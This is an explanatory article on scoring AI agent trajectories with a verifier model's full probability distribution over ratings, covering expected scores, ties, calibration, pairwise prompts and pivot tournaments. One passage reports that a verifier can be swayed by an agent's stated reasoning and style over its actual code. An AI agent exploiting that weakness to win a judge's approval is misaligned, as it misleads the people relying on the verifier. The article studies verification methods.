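# Using a model's full output distribution over scores, rather than a single rating, to verify and select agent outputs

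## How a language model scores an agent's work

A language model that rates a piece of work on a scale of 1 to 5 computes a probability for each rating and then writes one rating. Most systems keep only the written rating. Some methods use the probabilities to score the work, usually by averaging the ratings weighted by their probabilities, and then compare scores to pick one of several attempts at the same task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this approach and applies it to AI agents in coding, robotics and medicine.

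### Agents, attempts and the choice between them

An agent is a language model that runs commands or calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, until it declares the task finished. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its messages, commands and results. Terminal-Bench V2 is a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. In one task, the agent gets a slow database query and must write a faster one with the same output. When the agent has finished, a hidden test determines whether the attempt passed.

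Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent given the same task twice will produce two different trajectories, and one may pass where the other fails. Developers take advantage of this by running the agent several times and submitting one result, which is called best-of-n selection. Each attempt is called a candidate.

Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt chosen at random. The oracle ceiling is the success rate of a perfect selector on the same pool, or the share of tasks that at least one candidate solves. The gap between them is the most that selection can gain over a random pick. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the trajectories from the whole Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard, the oracle ceiling was 98.9% (88 of 89 tasks). But that pool mixes many agents built on many models, and adding attempts to a pool can only raise its ceiling. For five attempts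 per task by one agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they report a Pass@1 of 83.1% and a ceiling of 92.1%. That nine-point gap is a more realistic estimate of what a developer with one good agent could gain from selection.

*CliffCompaction* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out that nobody has an oracle outside a benchmark. A developer who runs an agent on a real task might have five trajectories but no hidden test to choose among them. One option is to use a verifier, a language model that scores or compares the candidates without seeing the correct answer.

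How well an ordinary verifier does this job varies a great deal with the model. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, collected 32 attempts at each of 100 terminal tasks from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model of nine billion parameters. They gave each verifier the task and the log of one attempt at a time, asked for a brief analysis followed by a score between 0.00 and 1.00, and selected the attempt with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Pass@1 on this pool was 42.0% and the oracle ceiling was 85.0%. With GLM-5.2, a model of 744 billion parameters, as the verifier, the selected attempts passed 64.6% of the time. The authors express such results as the share of the gap recovered:

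(success rate of the selected attempts − Pass@1) / (oracle ceiling − Pass@1)

GLM-5.2 recovered 22.6 of 43.0 points, or 53%. Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, recovered 28%. On one task from a harder benchmark, only one of Qwen's 32 attempts had passed, but it scored 31 of them as successes. The attempt it selected passed 3% of the time, the same as a random pick.

These verifiers wrote a number, and the selector used only that number. The way a model writes a number shows what else was available at that moment.

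### From tokens to a score distribution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more likely token. Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

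Suppose a verifier has read a trajectory and is about to write its rating. The logits for the tokens "3", "4" and "5" are 2.21, 4.00 and 3.31, and the others are low enough to ignore. Raising *e* to these powers gives 9.1, 54.6 and 27.4, which sum to 91.1. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. These make up the score distribution, which is the probability of every rating on the scale at the position where the verifier writes the rating.

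Programs that call a model over the internet receive these probabilities, if at all, as logprobs. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so it is 0 for a probability of 1 and negative for anything less likely. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide to this feature in Google's API, Dong (2025) asks Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot". The illustrative output gives "Neutral" a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. The API can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which is enough for most rating scales.

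The three probabilities in Dong's example add up to a little over 99%, and the rest belongs to other tokens. The usual remedy is to divide each label's probability by the total for all the valid labels. For a verifier that answers yes or no, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that divides the total probability of the tokens that express "yes" by the total probability of the tokens that express either answer. Each total can include several tokens because "Yes" and "YES", for example, may be different tokens with the same meaning.

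Not every provider returns logprobs. Kwok and colleagues report that the public APIs for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't provide them. In a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, one developer complains that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them either, although the older 2.5 Flash did.

### Four ways to use the score distribution

The trajectory above is candidate A. For candidate B, the same verifier might assign probabilities of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5. This distribution is weighted more towards low ratings than A's. Whether the selector can use that difference depends on how the system converts each distribution into a score.

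The verifier can take the most likely rating, which is 4 for both A and B, so the candidates tie. This is the most common form of point rating, and repeating the calculation on the same text will give the same tie.

The system can sample a rating, drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. A then gets a 3 in 10% of draws, a 4 in 60% and a 5 in 30%. If the system draws one rating for each candidate, A scores higher in 49.5% of cases, B scores higher in 9.5%, and they tie in 41%. A sampled rating is still a point rating, and it reflects some of the difference between A and B, but noisily.

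A system can sample the score many times and average the results. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a paper on agents that act in physical environments, does this with yes-or-no verdicts. Its verifier judges each proposed action several times, counting each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, and the system carries out the action with the highest average. For A and B, the average scores approach 4.2 and 3.7 as the number of draws grows. With 16 draws each, A has the higher average about 99 times in 100.

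Or the system can compute the figure towards which those averages settle, directly from the probabilities. This is the expected score, the sum of each rating times its probability:

A: 0.10 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.2

B: 0.35 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.7

| How the system gets its score | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest rating | 4 | 4 | Always a tie |
| One sampled rating | 3, 4 or 5 | 3, 4 or 5 | A ahead 49.5%, tie 41%, B ahead 9.5% |
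| Average of 16 sampled ratings | near 4.2 | near 3.7 | A ahead about 99% |
| Expected score | 4.2 | 3.7 | A always ahead |

For a yes-or-no verifier, the expected score is the probability of "yes". *Auditing the Judge* describes the sampled verdict as a one-bit degradation of that probability, since it records only "yes" or "no" and loses how close the decision was.

Averaging many sampled ratings gives the same answer as computing the expected score only if the text before the rating stays the same. Verifiers often write an analysis first, and the probabilities at the score position depend on what that analysis concluded. If the verifier starts again, it may write a different analysis, notice a different error and produce a different distribution. Even an exactly computed expected score misses this variation, which averaging over many complete runs captures, so the two approaches can be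 combined as well as compared.

The expected score also treats the ratings as evenly spaced, so the step from 3 to 4 counts as much as the step from 4 to 5, but the model may not use the scale that way. The spacing makes no difference in the example, because A has less probability than B on the lowest of the three ratings and more on the highest, so any values that increase with the rating would put A ahead. The spacing can decide which candidate wins when one has its probability spread over both ends of the scale and the other has it all in the middle.

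### Ranking, ties and calibration

A selector needs to rank candidates for the same task correctly. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect trajectory for one task, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct one gets the strictly higher score. The tie rate is the share in which both get the same score. Kwok and colleagues found that a verifier restricted to its most likely rating tied on 26.7% of pairs from Terminal-Bench V2 when it judged each pair once.

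A judge can produce many ties even when it scores on a fine scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs tied. If all the candidates tie, the selector chooses at random. In Landesberg's illustration, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Selecting with a judge that ties them gives an average quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for a perfect judge.

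Ties also make published accuracies hard to compare, because authors count them differently. Suppose a verifier judges 100 pairs and gets 60 right, 15 wrong and 25 tied. Its pairwise accuracy is 60% if ties count as errors, 72.5% if each tie earns half a point, as a coin toss would on average, and 80% if ties are excluded. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of the pairs where it expressed a preference, but its accuracy was 55.2% with half credit for ties, not far above chance. The definition of a tie also varies. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, defines a tie as a pair on which the model's preference flips when the two texts change places.

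A verifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the trajectories to which it gives a 70% chance of being correct are correct. A verifier can rank candidates perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose one gives two correct candidates probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95, and two incorrect candidates 0.93 and 0.91. Its pairwise accuracy is 100% because it scores every correct candidate above every incorrect one, and a selector that picks the highest score from this pool will pick a correct candidate. But its average probability is 94%, when only half the candidates are correct. A second verifier that gives all four a probability of 0.50 is perfectly calibrated on this pool, but its scores can't help a selector choose between them.

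The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probabilities, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. The first verifier scores 0.42 and the second 0.25, so choosing by Brier score would favor the second, even though it cannot rank outputs.

In practice, too, a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, a model reads an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and has to say whether it contains enough information to answer a given question in full. The guide lists a question about the concepts she built with Charles Babbage as only partly covered, but the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%. A developer deciding whether to trust a single result, or whether to stop an agent midway, needs calibrated probabilities,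 which match how often the model is right, but choosing the best of five results only requires ranking them correctly. The terms used in the literature blur this distinction. Kwok and colleagues call their scores "better-calibrated" because correct and incorrect trajectories lie further apart, but that is evidence about ranking, not calibration.

Kwok and colleagues hold that the score distribution contains information that a point rating discards, so a selector that uses the expected score will choose better. A simpler explanation of their results is that any method of breaking ties would help, and that averaging repeated samples from the verifier works as well without access to logprobs. A more basic objection is that the probabilities themselves may be poor evidence of uncertainty, especially under saturation, when nearly all the probability is on one rating and the expected score provides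 no more information than the point rating. Another view is that verifiers choose badly because they lack evidence about whether the work is correct, and that expressing the same mistaken judgement on a finer scale will not provide that evidence.

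## The case for reading the whole distribution

A verifier may give two attempts of similar quality the same rating even when its written analysis identifies a difference between them. Kwok and colleagues describe two attempts at the slow-query task in Terminal-Bench V2 that both produced a faster query. In the correct attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed one, the agent built a new database and never checked that the queries agreed on the real one. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, described this difference in its analysis, but in mild phrases such as "slightly cleaner". When it gave a single rating from 1 to 5, the attempts tied in 88 of 100 repetitions. Expected scores on the same scale never tied, and the correct attempt scored higher in 69 repetitions and the failed one in 31.

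Kwok and colleagues treat this spread of probability across ratings as information that a single rating discards. They argue that the spread captures the model's existing assessment of a trajectory more precisely than one rating can, not that a finer scale adds new information about the trajectory. Since the model already computes these probabilities, using them requires no training. The alternative is to train a reward model, a model built specifically to score outputs, but they argue that reward models depend on their training data and often fail in new domains.

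Most of this argument is older than AI agents that work in terminals. It grew out of research on whether models can recognize their own mistakes.

### The probability of "True"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then judge their own answers. They showed the model the question and its proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". Their score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True". They worked mainly with models trained only to predict text, the largest with 52 billion parameters.

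The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, math word problems and short Python programs. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Nobody had trained these models to produce such a score, so the result supports the claim that the probabilities already contain useful judgements.

Getting these results took some care with the prompt. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was usually near 50%. Adding examples seemed to help mainly with calibration, and did less to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgements considerably on short answers, but less on programs and worked math solutions. It may therefore also help less with scoring an agent's work, which is longer still.

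Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at a model trained further on human preferences, as most chatbots are. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, which they attribute to such training concentrating probability on the most rewarded behavior. Dividing the logits by 2.5 before applying softmax largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. For a single true-or-false verdict, this correction cannot change which candidate ranks higher, because it shrinks the difference between the two logits by the same factor for every candidate. With more than two possible ratings, the correction can change the ranking, because it shifts probability from the most likely rating to the others, which may move the expected score further for one candidate than for another.

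### From integer ratings to a weighted score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to an ordered scale. It has a model rate machine-written text, such as a summary of a news article, for a quality such as coherence. The model first writes evaluation steps based on the task description and the criteria. The system then adds these steps, the article and the summary to the prompt and asks for a rating from 1 to 5.

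The paper reports two problems with using that rating directly. On some tasks one digit dominated, often 3, so the ratings varied little and correlated poorly with human judgements. The models also tended to give whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties between texts of different quality. The paper instead weights each possible rating by its probability and adds the results, which gives the expected score.

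OpenAI's GPT-3.5 provided the token probabilities that this requires, but GPT-4 did not, so G-Eval sampled 20 ratings from GPT-4 and used the frequency of each rating as an estimate of its probability. The resulting score can only move in steps of 0.05, which is still much finer than whole numbers. G-Eval's headline results therefore come from counting sampled ratings, not from reading the model's distribution.

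The main test was SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The authors measured agreement with two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, which equal 1 when the method and the human raters put the summaries in the same order and are near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The averages over the four qualities were:

| Model and source of probabilities | Measure | Weighted score | Plain rating |
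|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 20 samples | Spearman | 0.514 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4, 20 samples | Kendall | 0.418 | 0.446 |
| GPT-3.5, token probabilities | Spearman | 0.401 | 0.346 |
| GPT-3.5, token probabilities | Kendall | 0.320 | 0.317 |

With GPT-4, weighting raised the Spearman correlation by only 0.012. Removing the evaluation steps instead of the weighting lowered it by about as much, to 0.500. The best earlier method that Liu and colleagues tested scored 0.474, so GPT-4 would have beaten it even with plain ratings. GPT-3.5 gained more, 0.055, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether real token probabilities work better than sampled estimates.

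The fall in GPT-4's Kendall correlation is harder to interpret. This measure compares the number of pairs that the method and the human raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues argue that it favors plain ratings, because a tied pair counts as neither. Their argument has some merit, but if the weighted score had ordered those tied pairs as reliably as plain ratings ordered the rest, the correlation should not have fallen. The weighted score was probably less reliable on the pairs that plain ratings had tied, which were the ones it was supposed to separate.

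Researchers in other fields have since adopted the method. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score the safety of model responses from 0 to 100. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) still estimates the distribution by sampling, running the judge 20 times.

*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), one of these applications, used GPT-4o-mini to rate the climate disclosures of 1,416 European companies from 1 to 5. The weighted average worked better than a single sampled rating. But most of the weighted scores were close to whole numbers, because the model nearly always put the vast majority of the probability on one rating. This limits how much weighting can help with the problem of a dominant digit.

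### Reasoning before the verdict

G-Eval's evaluation steps are general instructions, and the model can apply them without writing down what it found in a particular text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write out a check of each solution before judging it.

At the time, most verifiers for math problems were classifiers, which read a solution and output a number between 0 and 1 without any written reasoning. The simplest version of the new verifier answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes". A second version first works through the solution step by step, and the system reads the probability of "Yes" after that reasoning. Since one chain of reasoning may miss an error that another finds, the system samples *K* chains, normally 32, and averages the results:

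score = (*P*₁(Yes) + *P*₂(Yes) + … + *P*ₖ(Yes)) / *K*

In one example, Tim subscribes to two streaming services that cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for the bundle. The proposed solution uses $10 as the combined price and gets a total of $8. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the reasoning verifier gave it 0.0015.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the reasoning verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. The verifier was a fine-tuned Gemma model with nine billion parameters. It also improved results on the much harder MATH benchmark from 28% to 44.6%, although it had trained only on grade-school problems.

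Most of these large gains seem to come from the reasoning. The simple version, which reads the probability of "Yes" before any reasoning, performed about as well as the classifiers or slightly better. The paper's worked examples also suggest that the probabilities added little once the model had reasoned. Two other incorrect solutions received averaged scores of 0.438 and 0.2498. If each of the 32 chains had ended in a plain "Yes" or "No", 14 and 8 votes for "Yes" would have produced 0.4375 and 0.25. The scores would be this close to those fractions if nearly every chain put almost all its probability on one word, and counting the written verdicts would then give practically the same result. In these cases, the useful uncertainty came from disagreement between the chains rather than from the probabilities on the final token, though two examples can't show whether that holds across the whole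 benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also disagree with the claim that training is unnecessary. Their fine-tuned Gemma models did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that they only prompted to act as a judge, and they conclude that verifiers need training. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training, because the prompted judge took a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of averaging probabilities. Gemini 1.0 Pro is also far weaker than the models available to Kwok and colleagues, so the result is weak evidence of what prompting alone can achieve now.

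Another group independently developed nearly the same design. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), a report on a math competition, credits Mahan and colleagues with a concurrent method that also scores correctness by the log probabilities of words like "Yes" and "No".

### Yes and No for software agents

Verifiers for software agents adopted the two-word verdict. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested one on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent must change the code to resolve each issue, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded.

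The verifier is a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,636 trajectories, half of them successful, to answer with a YES or NO token. It reads the problem statement, the agent's commands and their output, and the resulting code change. The score is the probability of YES, normalized over the two tokens.

The agent resolved 20.6% of the issues with one attempt and 32.0% when the verifier chose among 16 attempts. An oracle that picked a correct attempt whenever one existed would have resolved 42.8%, so the verifier closed 51% of the gap between a single attempt and the oracle. A verifier that only wrote YES or NO could not have selected this way, because all the attempts it marked YES would tie.

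The verifier's success depended on its training data. In a separate experiment with eight attempts per issue, Pan and colleagues reached about 27% when they trained the verifier on a mixture of trajectories from their own agent and from GPT and Claude models. With only the GPT and Claude trajectories, the result leveled off at around 22%. This fits Kwok and colleagues' complaint that a trained reward model may learn to recognize good work by one agent and do worse on another's.

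*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) used the same normalized score with a smaller verifier (14 billion parameters) and a stronger agent. The agent resolved 34.4% of the issues in one attempt and 64.4% in at least one of 26 attempts. Selecting attempts by the YES probability leveled off at 42–43%, a little over a quarter of the gain that perfect selection would give. Combining the verifier with tests written by another model reached 51%. The lower share doesn't show that the scoring method got worse, since the verifier was smaller and the pool of attempts was larger and different.

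### From a summary to a trajectory

A judge of news summaries compares a few sentences with an article, but a verifier of agent outputs often has to read much more. The successful trajectories that Pan and colleagues collected to train their agent averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, and for the verifier they kept only trajectories of up to 32,000 tokens. Whether the work is correct may depend on one command in a trajectory, as with the query that the agent never compared on the real database.

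Trajectories also contain the agent's account of what it is doing. Jain and colleagues found that their verifier could respond to the agent's stated thoughts and to stylistic features at the expense of the final code. Summaries can also mislead, but they don't usually include an explanation of why they are good.

SummEval also measures success differently from agent selection. It correlates the judge's scores with graded human ratings, so the order of all the summaries matters. In a software task, each attempt passes or fails its tests, and the selector only has to rank a working attempt first, though it fails the task if that one choice is wrong. A method that orders mediocre summaries more finely may therefore be no better at selecting attempts.

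The SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym verifiers already evaluated whole trajectories using only two possible answer words. Kwok and colleagues nonetheless credit their fine-grained scores with making this possible, and contrast their method with earlier reward models that judged only intermediate steps or final outcomes. Their verifier is new in that it needs no training for the task and scores on an ordered scale.

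### Two words or a scale

After normalization, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" sum to 1, so a yes-or-no verdict contains a single number. That number can represent the estimated probability that an attempt succeeded. It can't directly show how close an attempt that certainly failed came to succeeding, because a near miss and a complete failure should both receive a confident "No".

An ordered scale can place a near miss at 3 or 4 and a complete failure at 1. This is useful for tracking how far unfinished work has got. Kwok and colleagues report that TOPReward, a robotics method that uses the probability of "True", tends to jump to 1.0 almost immediately and can then no longer track progress.

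However, averaging the distribution into an expected score discards some of its detail. If a verifier puts all its probability on 3 for one attempt and splits it equally between 1 and 5 for another, both have an expected score of 3. A selector that uses only this score can't distinguish the mediocre attempt from the one that is either very good or very bad.

When only complete success counts, selecting by expected score can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a verifier assigns one attempt a 4 (a small defect) with probability 0.9 and a 5 (entirely right) with probability 0.1. It assigns another attempt a 5 with probability 0.7 and a 1 (entirely wrong) with probability 0.3. The expected scores are 4.1 and 3.8, so the selector picks the first. But if only a 5 means that the hidden test will pass, the first has a 10% chance of passing and the second has a 70% chance. With the same probabilities,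 a verifier asked "Will this pass?" would favor the second.

How often this happens depends on how the prompt defines the ratings. Kwok and colleagues ask for correctness on a scale from 1 to 20, where 1 is incorrect, 10 is borderline and 20 is correct. A verifier that is confident of a small but fatal defect should therefore give a low rating, which makes the scale more like a yes-or-no question with finer gradations. Asking for overall quality instead encourages the verifier to give partial credit to work that will fail.

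## How LLM-as-a-Verifier scores, compares and selects

To choose between candidates, Kwok and colleagues show the verifier two trajectories at a time, and it analyzes and scores both in the same reply. The system turns the two scores into a preference for one trajectory, and a tournament combines the preferences from many pairs into a final choice.

### The prompt and the letter scale

The prompt tells the model that it is an expert reviewer in the relevant field, then gives the evaluation criterion, the task and the two trajectories, labeled A and B. The model has to analyze each trajectory carefully and finish with two scores from 1 to 20, the first in score_A tags and the second in score_B tags.

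In practice the verifier writes letters instead of numbers because a capital letter is normally a single token, so the probabilities at one position can cover the whole scale. A number such as 17 may take two tokens, "1" and then "7". The probability of "1" as the first digit would then include the worst rating, 1, and every rating from 10 to 19. Separating these ratings would require the probabilities of the second digit after each possible first digit, but an API returns them only after the first digit the model actually wrote.

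msgflux, a software library with its own implementation of the method, also keeps its scale letter-based because letters are more stable than numbers for extracting logprobs. Its 20-level scale runs from A, the best score, to T, the worst. On the scale of 1 to 20, A is therefore worth 20, B is worth 19, and so on down to T, which is worth 1.

### Reading the probabilities

After its analysis, the verifier writes the opening tag for the first score and then a letter. The system reads the logprobs at that letter's position, then does the same for the second score. In most of the experiments, the verifier is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returns up to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and this limits granularity in practice. The msgflux library allows up to 26 levels, one for each letter, but 20 tokens cannot cover them all.

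Even on a 20-letter scale, some letters may be missing from the list because a lowercase letter or a letter preceded by a space can take up a place. The missing letters are the least likely ones, so the loss is usually small, but the system should still normalize the remaining letters' probabilities before computing an expected score.

Suppose the verifier gives the first trajectory a D (worth 17) with probability 0.50, a C (worth 18) with probability 0.30 and an F (worth 15) with probability 0.15. The remaining 0.05 goes to tokens outside the scale. The probability-weighted sum is 16.15, and dividing it by 0.95, the total probability of the three letters, gives an expected score of 17.0. Without the division, the missing 5% would count as a rating of zero. The missing share can differ between trajectories, so skipping the division could change which one scores higher. The paper's formula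 omits the division, but the released code performs it.

For models that do not return logprobs, Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround that uses two models. GPT-5.5 first reads the two trajectories, writes out its reasoning and scores each from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then receives the task, the trajectories and this reasoning, and scores the trajectories on the 20-letter scale. The system takes the score distribution from Gemini's logprobs. This requires a second model call for each judgement. The distribution shows how Gemini rates the trajectories after reading GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may differ from how uncertain GPT-5.5 was.

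### Averaging over criteria and repeats

One reply gives one expected score for each trajectory. The full score, Equation 3.1 in the paper, averages many of them:

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g)

Here x is the task, τ is the trajectory and c is one of the C criteria. Each v_g is one of the G letters on the scale, p is the probability of that letter, and φ gives its value, such as 17 for D. The innermost sum is the expected score from a single reply. The two outer sums and the division by CK average it over K repeats and C criteria. By default, Kwok and colleagues use 20 letters, eight repeats and three criteria, so a trajectory's score in each pair is the average of 24 expected scores.

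The system then maps the score to the range from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest possible value and dividing by the length of the scale:

(R − 1) / (20 − 1)

An average of 17 becomes 16/19, or 0.842, and an average of 12 becomes 11/19, or 0.579.

The paper uses G inconsistently. In the equation, G is the number of letters on the scale. But the paper also reports results for G = 1, and a one-letter scale would give every trajectory the same score. Those results make sense if G there means the number of logprobs the system reads, so that G = 1 uses only the most likely letter. The introduction supports this reading by describing the experiment as scaling "the number of extracted token logits". Reading more of the probabilities on a fixed scale is a different change from giving the model a finer scale, so a gain from one is not evidence that the other helps.

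For coding tasks, the three criteria are:

- Specification: does the trajectory satisfy all the requirements of the task?
- Output: does the format of the final output match what the task expects?
- Errors: are the logs and tool outputs free of signs of failure?

Kwok and colleagues argue that "Is this trajectory correct?" combines several questions, and that a verifier given all of them at once tends to focus on whichever is most noticeable in the prompt. In the slow-query task, for example, a file can have the right format, a single SQLite query without comments, but the query can still return the wrong rows. That file could deserve a high score for output and a low one for specification.

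The three criteria count equally, so a high score on two of them can make up for a low score on the third. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026), which uses a verifier's feedback to repair candidates as well as rank them, treats some criteria as necessary conditions and multiplies their scores, so that one low score pulls down the whole. Suppose one trajectory scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 on the three criteria, and another scores 0.65 on each. The first has the higher average (0.70 against 0.65), but the second has the higher product (0.27 against 0.18). If the 0.20 reflects a violated requirement that the hidden test checks, averaging selects an attempt that will fail. But multiplying makes it more likely that a single mistaken low score will eliminate a good candidate.

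Tomihari and Ichikawa also derive some of their criteria separately for each problem. LLM-as-a-Verifier uses the same coding criteria for every task, and Kwok and colleagues list the use of hand-designed criteria as a limitation that learned or automatically generated ones might remove.

### Two trajectories in one prompt

The probability in Equation 3.1 depends on more than the task, the criterion and the one trajectory shown in the formula. The verifier sees both trajectories when it writes each score, so the score also depends on the other trajectory and on which of the two comes first. It depends too on the analysis the verifier writes before scoring, which changes from one repeat to the next, although the formula uses the same probability for every repeat. And because the model writes one token at a time, the distribution for the second trajectory also depends on the letter already written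 for the first.

The algorithm computes new scores for both trajectories each time it compares a pair, so the same trajectory may score 0.84 when compared with one trajectory and 0.75 when compared with another.

This can be an advantage because one trajectory may contain evidence about the other. In the slow-query example, the agent in the failed attempt gave up on the original query after five minutes and two seconds, but the same query finished after five minutes and three seconds in the correct attempt. A verifier that reads both attempts can infer that the direct comparison was feasible. With only the failed attempt, it might accept a test on an indexed copy of the database as a reasonable way around a query that seemed never to finish.

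A shared prompt can also remove some noise, because the comparison uses only the gap between the two scores. If the verifier is unusually strict in one run, both scores may fall while the gap stays about the same.

A drawback of scoring attempts in pairs is that the scores are relative. A mediocre attempt may score higher when paired with a poor one than with a good one, so a developer cannot safely treat 0.84 as a fixed level of quality or compare it with a score from another pair. Each call must also process two full trajectories.

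### From a score gap to a preference

The system converts the two scores into a preference with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. In this model each player has a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the probability that one player beats the other. Statisticians normally estimate the strengths from the results. Kwok and colleagues instead insert the verifier's scores directly as strengths:

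P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

With scores of 0.842 and 0.579, the gap is 0.263 and the preference is 0.565. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap can never be larger than 1 or smaller than −1. The preference can therefore only run from 0.269 to 0.731. Over this range the formula is almost a straight line, 0.5 plus a quarter of the gap:

| Gap on the 20-letter scale | Gap after mapping | Preference | Straight line |
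|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 0.053 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| 5 letters | 0.263 | 0.565 | 0.566 |
| 10 letters | 0.526 | 0.629 | 0.632 |
| 19 letters | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.750 |

These preferences are not probabilities that one trajectory is better. Even a perfect verifier that gave every correct trajectory 20 and every incorrect one 1, with complete certainty, would produce a preference of only 73% for the correct one.

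If the formula multiplied the gap by a scale factor of 10, a gap of 0.263 would give a preference of 0.93. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining comparisons from several language-model judges, includes such a factor for each judge to reflect how reliable the judge is. The formula in LLM-as-a-Verifier has no scale factor. Adding one would not change which trajectory is ahead in a single pair, but it can affect the result when the system combines many pairs.

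### What a tournament adds up

The simplest tournament is a round robin, in which every candidate meets every other. Each comparison produces a preference for each candidate, such as 0.565 for one and 0.435 for the other. The system averages each candidate's preferences across its comparisons and selects the candidate with the highest average. Because the preference is nearly linear in the score gap, this average is about 0.5 plus a quarter of the candidate's average score margin over its opponents, so the tournament roughly ranks candidates by that margin.

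If every trajectory had one fixed score, a round robin would always select the highest-scoring trajectory, which the system could also find by scoring each candidate separately. The tournament can select a different trajectory only because scores vary between opponents and between runs. Separate scoring with more repeats could average out the variation between runs using less compute. The argument for comparing pairs therefore depends on the verifier judging better when it sees two trajectories side by side.

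When scores depend on the opponent, averaging margins and counting wins can select different candidates. Suppose one candidate beats each of its three opponents by 0.02, while another loses to the first by 0.02 but beats the remaining two by 0.30 each. The first has the most wins, but its average preference is 0.505, compared with 0.548 for the second. An earlier release of the method by Kwok and colleagues selected the candidate with the most wins, so it would choose the first, whereas the later formula chooses the second. This is sensible if gaps of 0.02 are mostly noise, but a large margin over a very weak attempt can then outweigh a narrow loss to the main rival. A larger scale factor would make the result closer to a count of wins.

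### The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament

A round robin with N candidates needs N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples the work. Kwok and colleagues propose a cheaper schedule, the Probabilistic Pivot Tournament, in which every candidate meets a few strong candidates called pivots instead of the whole field. It works as follows:

1. The system arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each one with its two neighbors. This takes N comparisons. Every candidate appears once as trajectory A and once as trajectory B, so that a general preference for either position tends to cancel out.
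2. It ranks the candidates by their average preference from these two comparisons and makes the top k the pivots.
3. It compares every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with each other, skipping any pair that already met in the ring.
4. It combines the preferences from the ring and the pivot rounds, divides each candidate's total by its number of comparisons and selects the highest average.

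The system chooses pivots from the leaders so that it uses the remaining comparisons on candidates that are likely to be correct. If it chose pivots at random, many comparisons could show only that most candidates beat a very weak one.

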